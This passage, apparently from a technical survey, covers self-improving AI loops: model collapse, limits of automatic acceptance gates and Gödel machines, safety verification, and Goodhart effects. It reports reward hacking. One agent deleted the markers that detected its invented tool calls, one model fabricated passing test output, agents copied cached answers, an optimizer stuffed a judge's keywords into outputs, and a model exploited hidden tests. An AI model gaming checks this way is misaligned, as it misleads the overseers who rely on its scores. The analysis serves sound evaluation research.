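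A judge can also be less independent than it looks. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models on sequences generated by simple rules, and examined the part of each model's predictions that no combination of those rules could explain. These unexplained parts correlated at 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. The researchers call the finding exploratory because they chose this test after another had shown no family effect. If the finding is confirmed, a judge from the same family as the system it evaluates may fail to correct the errors they share.

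### Correction towards what?

The mixture calculation assumes nothing about P except that it stays the same. The model becomes more accurate if P consists of accurate medical answers, but it would approach popular misconceptions about medicine at the same rate if P consisted of those. "Error" in the formula means distance from P, whether or not P is true or desirable. Grounding secures correction towards a standard, but someone still has to establish that the standard is good.

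Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, reach a similar conclusion for a verifier that filters data. They study linear regression, the problem of estimating the coefficients that relate one quantity to others. A model generates data points, and the verifier accepts those close enough to what its own estimate of the coefficients predicts. The model then retrains on the accepted points. Filtering reduces random error at first, but in the long run the model converges to the verifier's estimate, which the paper calls the verifier's "knowledge center". The verifier's strictness affects how fast the model converges but not where it ends up.

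Suppose the true slope of a line is 2 and the verifier's estimate is 2.3, with enough tolerance to accept 2 as possible. A model that starts with a slope of 3 moves down towards 2.3 and improves, but a model that starts at 2.1 moves up towards 2.3 and gets worse. An imperfect standard is therefore most useful to a system that is still worse than the standard. A system meant to surpass its evaluator would eventually need the evaluator to improve too.

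The example also shows that a yes-or-no rule can influence the direction of change as well as forbid some changes. Yi and colleagues' verifier applies its rule to the training data instead of to whole versions of the system, and this shifts the model's slope even though the true slope satisfies the rule. When the model's slope is 2.1, the filter removes more points on the low side than on the high side, so the next estimate rises. Designers who think of such a filter only as a safety limit may therefore be choosing where the model ends up without realising it.

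Even so, a flawed standard can be far better than none. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The images degraded severely without a verifier, but with one they became sharp and looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The theory predicts that such gains will level off, and may reverse, unless the verifier is unbiased.

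### How little grounding is enough

Nobody has established a general minimum for how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. Researchers broadly agree that models collapse when they train only on synthetic data, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as inevitable. It also reports that accumulating real data, instead of replacing it in each generation, can mitigate the problem. Results differ when some real data remain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that in a Gaussian model, where the data follow a bell curve, expected collapse grows with the square of the number of generations if synthetic data fully replace real data. It claims that keeping even 1 percent real data changes this behavior qualitatively. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a result by Dohmatob and others in which collapse persists even when real and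 synthetic data are mixed.

Part of the conflict may be about definitions, since Yi and colleagues point out that collapse has no widely agreed formal definition. A model whose error stops growing but remains above that of a model trained on real data could count as stable by one definition and collapsed by another. "Enough" also depends on how long one can wait. In the exact mixture model, a constant share of 1 percent eventually removes all the error, but removing half takes 69 updates.

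*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work underestimated the requirement because of how it measured distance. If two models each spread their probability evenly over half of 10,000 possible outputs, with no output in common, the Euclidean distance between their lists of probabilities is only 0.02. That distance shrinks as the number of possible outputs grows. The paper instead uses the Fisher-Rao distance, which is designed for probability distributions and is equally large for such a pair however many outputs there are.

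With this measure, they derive a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees the model will settle near a stable distribution, where "human data" means data from any fixed external source. For the error to shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of possible outputs, their bound requires this ratio to grow faster than n^2.5. The Euclidean analysis suggested that growth in proportion to n would be enough.

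The new bound is sufficient, but it can be far larger than necessary. For ten equally likely outputs, a model that learns without error, and sampling that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the theorem requires more than 200 human examples for every synthetic one. Yet in this case the paper's own equation for the training process reduces to a steady pull towards the human distribution, and it converges for any positive ratio of human to synthetic examples. The bound therefore gives an amount of external data that is safe under its assumptions, but it does not establish the minimum, which Marchi and colleagues describe as an open question.

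For tests, the corresponding question is how often a loop needs an accurate verdict. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model for those that pass. The experiment alternated a checker that made systematic mistakes with a fully accurate one. Where the flawed checker had only stalled progress, using the accurate one in every tenth step largely repaired the training. Where it had caused performance to collapse, infrequent accurate checks only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse took an accurate check in every second step.

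In the rescued runs, the model learned to combine correct reasoning with a pattern that the flawed checker always accepted. Because the flawed checker then rewarded every answer equally, only the accurate checker influenced what the model learned next. The amount of grounding a loop needs therefore seems to depend on how strongly its other signals push the model in the wrong direction. None of these results establishes how much grounding agents that edit their own code would need.

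## What an automatic acceptance test can guarantee

Even with a good external standard, a gate can accept a proposed change that is not an improvement or reject one that is. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete if it must judge arbitrary programs.

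### A candidate that defeats its gate

Moser and colleagues treat each version of a system as a program. A program may run forever, but the gate must always stop and either accept or reject. The true objective is a score, J, which need not be computable. To keep the proof simple, they set J to 1 if the program, given the input 0, stops and outputs 1, and to 0 otherwise. For a current version p and a candidate q, a sound gate accepts q only if J(q) > J(p), and a complete gate accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

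Theorem 1 states that no gate that always stops is both sound and complete for every p and q. Suppose someone had such a gate. Let p be a program that stops and outputs 0, so that its score is 0, and let q be a program that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, which is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement and is not complete. This construction requires q to have access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Patching the gate to recognise q doesn't help, because the same construction applied to the patched gate produces a new candidate on which it fails.

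The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as not all programs score the same. Success rate on a benchmark and expected reward in an environment both qualify.

Most of this was already implicit in Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide a nontrivial property of what other programs do. Once p is fixed, "better than p" is such a property, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, which they present as the formal counterpart of a system exploiting its evaluator. The parallel is loose, because the agents in the Infinity Machine exploited ordinary gaps in simple scoring programs, and better scoring programs closed them. Theorem 1 shows that even a gate designed to track the true objective exactly would fail on some candidate.

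The theorem is also a worst-case result. Every gate misclassifies at least one possible candidate, but the theorem does not establish how often a real system would propose one. A gate could be right about every change that a particular system ever proposes.

### Searching, randomness and secrecy

One good change is enough to keep the loop going, so a developer may not need a verdict on every possible change. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher that receives the current version and the code of the program that generates proposals. The searcher must return a real improvement whenever the program generates one, and it must never return anything else. Theorem 2 shows that no searcher that always stops can do this for every program that generates proposals.

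In the proof, the first proposal in the list, q, is self-referential. It runs the searcher on that same list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of the current version, which scores 0. If the searcher picks q, q fails, and if it picks a copy, the result is no better than the current version. If it reports that it found nothing, it has missed q, which then outputs 1.

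Random choices do not help either (Proposition 1). Suppose a gate can flip coins and must accept each real improvement with a probability of at least 2/3, and anything else with a probability of at most 1/3. If it stops however the coins land, it can make only a finite number of flips on any given proposal. An ordinary program could then try every possible sequence of flips and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. Accepting whenever this probability is at least 1/2 would give a sound and complete gate without randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

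Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for a system to build the defeating candidate on purpose. But that candidate exists even if no one can find it, so the general guarantee is still false. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because each verdict helps the system predict the next one. A gate that stores past proposals and changes its behaviour has the same problem, since some candidate defeats it in each of its possible states. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't a program.

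Secrecy may still be quite useful in practice. A developer cares about the changes a system is likely to propose, and a worst-case theorem doesn't account for how hard a bad proposal is to find.

### What time limits restore

Real tests have timeouts, so Moser and colleagues define a bounded score, J_T, which is 1 only if the program stops and outputs 1 within T steps. They also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. The searcher can then run the current version and each proposal for up to T steps, and return the first proposal that scores higher than the current version. By Theorem 3, this procedure always stops, returns only improvements in J_T, and finds one if the proposals include any, as long as they are all generated within the time limit.

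The self-referring candidate q fails because it runs out of time. Suppose the searcher runs q for at most T = 1,000 steps. But q begins by running the searcher, which begins by running q, and so on. After 1,000 steps q has not produced an output, so its bounded score is 0 and the searcher does not pick it. If q runs without a timeout, its call to the searcher eventually finishes without picking q, and q then outputs 1. By the true score, the searcher has missed an improvement.

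The restored guarantees therefore apply only to the bounded score, J_T. A correct but slow program also has a bounded score of 0, so the searcher may replace it with a fast program that is no better by the true score. Over many rounds, the bounded score can keep rising while the true score falls. Longer time limits do not remove this gap, even if the gate calculates a different limit for each case before testing, because there will always be programs that do something important after the limit.

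Most current self-improvement loops fall within this bounded setting because they run a limited number of tests on a limited number of proposals. For these loops, the impossibility theorems matter less than the gap between the bounded score and what the designers want.

### The Gödel machine

A gate can also stay sound by deliberately giving up completeness. The Gödel machine's gate does this by rejecting every change, good or bad, that comes without a proof of improvement. The gate only has to check that each line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, so it doesn't have to work out what an arbitrary program will do.

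Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes how the machine finds such proofs. The machine starts with one program that deals with its environment and another that searches for proofs. The search program generates possible rewrites of the machine's software together with attempted proofs that they are worthwhile. A successful proof must end with a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

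utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of keeping the current software

Utility typically means the machine's expected reward over its remaining lifetime, taking into account the resources used for computation. When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the search program.

The right-hand side includes both the current software's performance and the possibility of finding a better rewrite later, since the search continues if the machine keeps its software. Suppose a rewrite available now is worth 10 units, but waiting would lead to one worth 15, with 1 unit lost to the delay. Keeping the current software is then worth 14, so the first rewrite does not satisfy the target theorem. Any rewrite that does satisfy it is better than waiting for whatever the present search might produce, and Schmidhuber calls such a change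 globally optimal.

Because utility covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, a proof also has to account for the changes that the new software will later make. The machine can replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current one. This condition kept the library robot from assigning 1,000 to every outcome.

The machine's guarantee depends on its axioms and its utility function. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, since inconsistent axioms would prove every statement and so permit any rewrite. The axioms must also be true for a rewrite to deliver the promised utility. If an axiom says that a robot's battery lasts ten hours when it really lasts six, the machine could prove that a longer route will bring more reward, and the robot would stop halfway even though the proof was valid and the acceptance test worked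 as designed. If the utility function is badly chosen, the machine would make changes that provably serve the wrong goal.

The machine must also ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Moser and colleagues show that with their two-valued score, every proof-based gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer can list everything such a gate would accept by generating all possible proofs. No computer can list all the real improvements, because that would require identifying every program that never outputs 1. If the gate missed only a finite number of improvements, adding them to its list would give a complete list, which is impossible.

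With this score, all the unavoidable misses involve a current version that runs forever. If the current version stops with some output other than 1 and the candidate outputs 1, a record of the two runs is enough to prove the improvement. The gate cannot accept the improvement when the current version runs forever but no proof shows that it does. With richer scores, the candidate's behaviour can be just as hard to prove.

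Schmidhuber does not think the missed improvements are a serious objection. He points out that Rice's theorem deals with infinite domains, while a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. That seems right, and it resembles the escape in Theorem 3. He also argues that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, people cannot do much either. This is less convincing, because people often adopt useful changes without proof, and the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its benchmark scores that way. A Gödel machine can also weigh uncertain evidence, since its axioms include probability theory and its target theorem is about expected utility. But it also needs axioms about how its environment might behave, and for most real environments nobody knows how to write accurate ones.

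Finding the proofs could take too long to be practical. The machine's first search method tries programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets 1/10²⁰ of the search time, so the search may take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The machine can speed up its own search, but it has to find a first proof before it can make any change.

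A machine may also be unable to prove that a successor using the same axioms will make only good changes, because a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Moser and colleagues connect their results to earlier work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on this difficulty, known as the "Löbian obstacle". Schmidhuber answers that any proof of a target theorem automatically covers the later changes that follow from it. That is true once the machine has a proof, but the obstacle may prevent it from finding one.

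### Total risk and total benefit

Exhaustive tests and proofs both need an exact description of the environment. Theorem 3 extends to agents that interact with their surroundings, but only under strict conditions, such as finite sets of possible actions and observations, and probabilities that the gate can compute exactly. Without such a description, a gate has to work from estimates, and the risk of error accumulates over the life of the loop. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether the total risk can stay finite while the total benefit grows without limit.

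Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the change proposed at step n if that change is unsafe. Let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … < ∞ and TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … = ∞.

A gate that always accepts one unsafe change in a thousand fails the first condition because its total risk rises by 1 every thousand steps. A gate whose risks follow the earlier series 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on meets the condition because that series has a finite sum. If the errors are independent, this second gate has a 50 percent chance of never accepting an unsafe change, even if every proposal is unsafe.

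The second condition rules out a gate that stays safe by accepting almost nothing. The second sum, which Scrivens calls "utility", is the number of changes the gate would accept on average if every proposal were safe. Each accepted change counts equally, whether or not it improves the system.

The main negative result concerns gates that classify changes by measured features, as a trained safety filter might. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in these features, a rule strict enough to exclude almost all unsafe changes will also exclude most safe ones. Scrivens expresses this as a bound on the true positive rate, TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, where C and β depend on the overlap and β is less than 1. If δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, and the overlap meets a further technical condition, the true positive rates have a finite sum, so the gate accepts only a limited number of safe changes,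 however long the loop runs.

Scrivens acknowledges an exception for risk that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/(n ln² n). The total risk is still finite, and a classifier can meet both conditions. The impossibility result therefore covers many risk schedules but not all. For the rest, Scrivens relies on a comparison over a limited number of steps. In a million steps, a classifier collects at most about 87 units of utility, while a "verifier" collects about 500,000.

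The 87 comes from a simple model. Each change has a single safety measurement, which follows one bell curve for safe changes and another for unsafe ones. The curves have the same spread, but the safe average is one standard deviation higher. The per-step risks may add up to at most 1 over the million steps, and the best policy is to spread them evenly, at one in a million per step. The gate must then reject any measurement less than 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. That threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the safe average, and only about 87 safe changes in a million reach it.

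The result depends heavily on the distance between the averages. With three standard deviations instead of one, the formula gives about 40,000, and with five it gives about 597,000, more than the verifier's figure. Scrivens reports much smaller distances, between 0.059 and 0.091, for three physical systems, and at 0.09 the classifier would collect less than 2 units. A gate with features that poor would be almost useless over a long run, but better features could change that.

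The verifier starts from a version of the system already shown to be safe. It accepts a new version only if the new weights are within a distance r = m/L of the safe ones. The safety margin, m, could be a robot's shortest distance from an obstacle, and L is an upper limit on how much the behaviour can change per unit of change in the weights. With a margin of 2 metres and an L of 4, r is 0.5. Any version inside that radius keeps the robot's path within 2 metres of the original path, so the robot cannot hit the obstacle. The risk is zero at every step, provided L is correct and the robot faces only the situations that the original check covered.

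The figure of 500,000 corresponds to a verifier that accepts half of all safe changes at every step, and Scrivens does not derive it from this design. In a test on GPT-2, an older language model, the verifier's true positive rate was 35.2 percent, which would give 352,000. A change counted as safe in that test if the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, stayed below twice its starting value, and L was an estimate. All 50 changes that Scrivens tested inside the radius were safe. The verifier would have rejected all 100 changes tested outside it, although 92 of them were also safe.

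The two gates in the comparison also receive different information. The classifier receives features in which safe and unsafe changes overlap, while the verifier receives all the weights, a version known to be safe and the value of L. A classifier could apply exactly the same rule if its features included the distance from the safe version. The verifier's advantage therefore comes from the information it receives, and the comparison doesn't show that classification is inherently worse.

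A count of accepted changes can also hide a lack of progress, because the verifier could accept a million changes while the system never moves further than r from its starting point. To go further, someone would have to establish that a new version is safe and measure from there. With the values of L that Scrivens calculates for four model designs, only about 2 to 12 ordinary training steps fit within the radius. Steady acceptance over a million steps would therefore require frequent new safety checks, and the comparison leaves out the resources they would take.

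### The Two-Gate rule

Limited test data are also a problem, because a system that tries enough changes will eventually find one that does well on the tests by luck. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a system that modifies itself keeps a basic guarantee of learning theory, which is that, given enough data from any distribution, it will probably find a predictor close to the best one available to it.

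The guarantee depends on the capacity of the family of predictors the system can choose from. A common measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern. Suppose a system classifies points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. With polynomials of degree 1, it can produce every pattern for two points but not for three, so the VC dimension is 2. With degree 9, it can match any labels on ten points, even random ones, so a perfect score on ten examples would be no evidence of learning. If the system can raise the degree whenever this improves its score, it can always fit the data perfectly without learning anything.

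Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if the set of all reachable predictors has a finite VC dimension. Their short proof applies a standard theorem to that set. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough. A version that contains a single fixed predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but a system that can move freely between such versions could still reach a predictor for every pattern of labels. An infinite VC dimension means that no guarantee covers every possible distribution, though the system may still learn well. Wang and colleagues note that modern neural networks often do far better than such worst-case bounds predict.

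Their Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it passes both of these tests:

- **Validation:** the new version's error on a separate set of validation examples must be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity:** all the predictors available to the new version must belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

ε is a margin for sampling error. With high probability, the measured error of every predictor in the fixed family is within ε of its true error. τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, a system with a measured error of 20 percent can accept only a version with a measured error of 15 percent or less. The old version's true error is then at least 18 percent and the new version's is at most 17, so the true error falls by at least 1 point. The system can reuse the same validation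 examples because ε covers the whole family at once. However, the designers must choose the family and the thresholds before looking at those examples.

This protection needs a lot of data. For n validation examples and a failure probability of δ, ε is roughly proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n). If we take the constant as 1 for illustration, then with K = 100, δ = 5 percent and 10,000 examples, ε is about 0.10, so each change would have to reduce the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. With a million examples, ε falls to about 0.01. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its strongest agents on at most 200 tasks. With 200 tasks, even K = 1 would require a gain of about 28 points from a single change, almost as much as the system improved over all 80 iterations.

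The rule also limits how many changes a system can accept. If the true error starts at 30 percent, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10 percent, and each accepted change lowers the true error by at least 1 percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 changes. The Two-Gate rule therefore fails Scrivens's requirement of unlimited acceptances, although each change it accepts is probably a real gain. With more data, the designers could choose a larger family, but they would need a new guarantee for it.

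Wang and colleagues assume that all the examples come independently from one unchanging distribution. An agent that takes on new kinds of work as it improves would violate this assumption. Their guarantee also requires the gate itself to stay fixed, or every change to it to preserve the same limit on capacity. If a system changes its model, tools and memory together, the limit has to apply to everything those changes make reachable in combination. Wang and colleagues say that finding a practical measure of this is an open problem.

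### The guarantees compared

| Gate | What it guarantees | Relative to what | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any program that must judge arbitrary programs | Soundness or completeness, but not both | The true score | Some candidate defeats every gate that aims for both |
| Exhaustive search with time limits, from Moser and colleagues | Returns only improvements, and finds one if the list contains any | The bounded score and a finite list of proposals | Ignores anything that happens after the time limit |
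| Schmidhuber's Gödel machine | Every rewrite raises expected utility | The machine's axioms, which must be consistent and true, and its utility function | Misses improvements it cannot prove, and may search impossibly long for proofs |
| Classifier with a risk budget | Total risk stays within the budget | The distributions of safe and unsafe changes | Rejects most safe changes over a long run if the two overlap heavily |
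| Scrivens's distance-based verifier | Accepts no unsafe change | A version already shown to be safe, the situations that check covered and a correct L | Confines the system to a small region until someone verifies a new version |
| Two-Gate rule, from Wang and colleagues | With high probability, each change lowers the true error by at least τ | One unchanging data distribution and a family of predictors fixed in advance | Needs many validation examples and allows a limited number of changes |

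## How a fixed metric is gamed

A gate can apply its metric without error and still accept changes that make a system worse, because the metric is only a proxy for what the designers want. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people start using it to control something. A simpler version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A self-improvement loop makes its metric a target in every round, since it favours any change that raises the score, whether or not the change improves the system.

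### Four ways a metric and a goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort Goodhart effects into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional effects come from luck. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. Suppose the true success rates of a loop's candidate agents follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a short test adds a random error of the same size. An agent that scores 20 points above the mean then has a true success rate only 10 points above the mean, on average. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact metric avoids this. Developers can correct for it with Bayes' rule, though, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers it the easiest kind to beat. The correction can change which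 agent ranks first if some agents took longer tests than others. For example, an agent that solves 7 of 10 tasks may be a worse choice than one that solves 120 of 200.

Extremal effects occur when optimisation moves a system into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. If a loop rewards faster programs, the first gains come from removing wasted work, so speed goes along with quality. Once no waste is left, a program can get faster only by skipping something useful, such as checking its input. These effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the relationship can change sharply.

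Causal effects occur when someone acts on a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned scorer may reward length, and a loop that adds the instruction "write longer answers" will raise the score without making the answers more informative. *Scaling Laws* also applies the term to loops that merely select the longest answers, while Manheim and Garrabrant reserve it for interventions like the added instruction.

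Adversarial effects involve an agent whose goals differ from those of the people who chose the metric. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a likely case. In a loop, one language model, the optimizer, rewrote another's instructions, and a third model judged the results. The judge checked whether the explanations for flagged contract clauses matched those of human reviewers, and it weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimizer rewrote the instructions so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system became no better at finding defects.

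*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that regressional effects hardly seem to be what the original law was about. Classifying a case as adversarial also depends on the agent's goals, which can be hard to establish. Wahi's optimizer, for example, may have had no aim except to raise the score, which its designers had told it to do.

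### Unhackable proxies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. A designer might hope to find such a proxy because it would stay safe however hard a system optimised it.

Suppose a maintenance agent can spend its time fixing bugs, closing security holes or doing nothing, and that an hour of each is worth 2, 3 and 0 respectively to its owners. The proxy gives 1 point for an hour of either repair and 0 for an idle hour. If the agent must spend all its time on one activity, the proxy is unhackable, because the only way to raise it is to switch from idling to repairs, which also raises the true value. If the agent can divide its time, the proxy becomes hackable. An agent that closes security holes 80 percent of the time and is otherwise idle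 earns 0.8 proxy points an hour and produces a true value of 2.4. Switching to fixing bugs full time raises the proxy to 1 but lowers the true value to 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward is normally hackable, meaning that a change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If an agent may use any policy, including policies that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant, so that every policy earns the same. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the agent takes that action there. An agent that can randomise can shift these frequencies slightly in almost any direction, and outside those two cases, some shift raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

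Useful unhackable proxies can exist for a finite set of policies, as in the variant where the agent must choose one activity. A self-improvement loop also compares only a finite number of versions. But before choosing the proxy, the designers would have to know which versions could arise, and a system that rewrites its own code produces versions nobody listed in advance.

The definition is strict, since a small loss between any two policies is enough to make a proxy hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition that uses a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulator. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does. For a self-improvement loop, the natural base policy is the starting version. The metric would then fail if the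 version with the best possible score earned less true reward than the starting version. Temporary losses along the way would not count.

### Altering the measurement

A system may alter a measurement, satisfy it without doing the task, or do honest work that it only partly covers. Knowing which of these happened helps in deciding what to protect. Fixing a metric by removing write access prevents only direct alteration of the metric itself.

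Even alteration can be indirect, as a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) shows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which powered its agents, tended to invent tool use when its input became very long. In one case it wrote a command and the results of six passing tests without running anything. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 iterations to find agents that avoided this, testing each agent on three tasks. The agent's code wrote special markers into its log whenever it used a real tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, half for a log with no sign of invented tool use and half for using real tools in every call to the model.

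One agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 without removing that code. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried fixes such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text when no tool had run.

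Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents. The functions did not change, but the agent altered the evidence they depended on, much as the library robot could hold a photograph in front of its camera. Designers therefore have to protect all of a metric's inputs as well as the scoring program.

The agent may not have been trying to deceive anyone. The comments in its edited code describe a move from text markers to a structured format, which could be read as routine cleanup. In the DGM's main runs, edits rarely fixed what they were meant to fix, so the loop may have produced this one by chance, and the scoring would have rewarded it whether or not it was deliberate.

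### Passing without doing the task

A system can also cheat without altering anything. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents that could read files found cached results from previous evaluations in their workspace. They copied the expected answers, which gave them a perfect score on 47 contract-analysis cases. When Wahi ran the same test in a clean sandbox without tools, the score was 68.1 percent. Making the answer files read-only would not have prevented this, because the agents only needed to read them.

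In 2022, *Scaling Laws* described adversarial manipulation as unlikely in its experiments because the models were not powerful enough, but warned that later models might be. METR (2026) found such behaviour when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, where cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

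The result depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives the model a horizon more than 20 times as long as the standard method does. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. A loop that used such a score to choose between versions would depend as much on its cheating detector as on its tasks.

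### Honest work on an incomplete measure

Proposition 2 in Moser and colleagues' paper gives an example of decline without any cheating. Suppose a system has six tasks. The gate counts the tasks the system gets right within a time limit, while the true score counts every right answer, regardless of time. The starting version gets all six right, but always too slowly. Each update makes the system fast enough at one more task but makes it fail another, so the gate's count rises while the true score falls.

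| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three updates raises the timed score, so a gate that is sound and complete for that score accepts them all. The system ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. None of the versions refers to the gate, and there is no adversary. The same construction works for any even number of tasks, and the true score always falls by half.

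The loss could also happen in a single update. The gate would accept a jump from the starting version to one that solves one task quickly and gets the other five wrong, because the timed score rises from 0 to 1. The timed score does set a minimum on the true score, since every answer it counts is also right by the true score. A system with a timed score of 3 therefore solves at least three tasks. But the timed score does not protect any ability it never counted. Whether this matters depends on the users. If they need every answer within the time limit, the slow answers were worthless to them and the updates are real improvements.

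Tests that a system writes for itself are especially likely to be incomplete. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked language models to build AI agents for business tasks such as checking invoices and rebooking flights. In one setting, the model writes its own tests and keeps a new version of the agent only if the score on those tests, the self-grade, rises. For 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers compared self-grades with scores on held-out tests, which the model never sees. They left out eight other builds whose self-grades had reached the maximum at the first step. On average, the self-grade rose by 16.9 points per build and the held-out score by 3.2. One build on the invoice task raised its self-grade by 54.9 points with no held-out gain.

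The 13 builds went through 24 optimisation steps. In 6 of these, the self-grade rose while the held-out score did not change. The self-grade rose in at most 17 steps altogether, so at least a third of the accepted versions brought no measurable gain. The self-grades were still somewhat informative, since the two scores moved in the same direction in 10 of the 11 steps where both changed. The gap seems more likely to come from easy tests than from cheating. The builders' test sets contained a median of only 7.5 cases, and 86 of 132 builds across all the models reached a nearly perfect self-grade.

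Even a professional benchmark can be faulty before anyone games it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described SWE-bench Verified, the set of tasks the DGM used, as increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the problems or solutions in training. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the faults arose because the tasks came from real software projects, which left some too strict, too vague or misleading. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable. Some of the tests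 it examined required the exact class names the original developers had chosen.

Faults like these can make a loop select the worse of two agents. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks reject correct work. An agent that doesn't cheat and solves 60 percent of the sound tasks scores 42. A weaker agent solves only half of the sound tasks, for 35 points. But it also passes 15 of the broken tasks by copying the original code, which raises its score to 50. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

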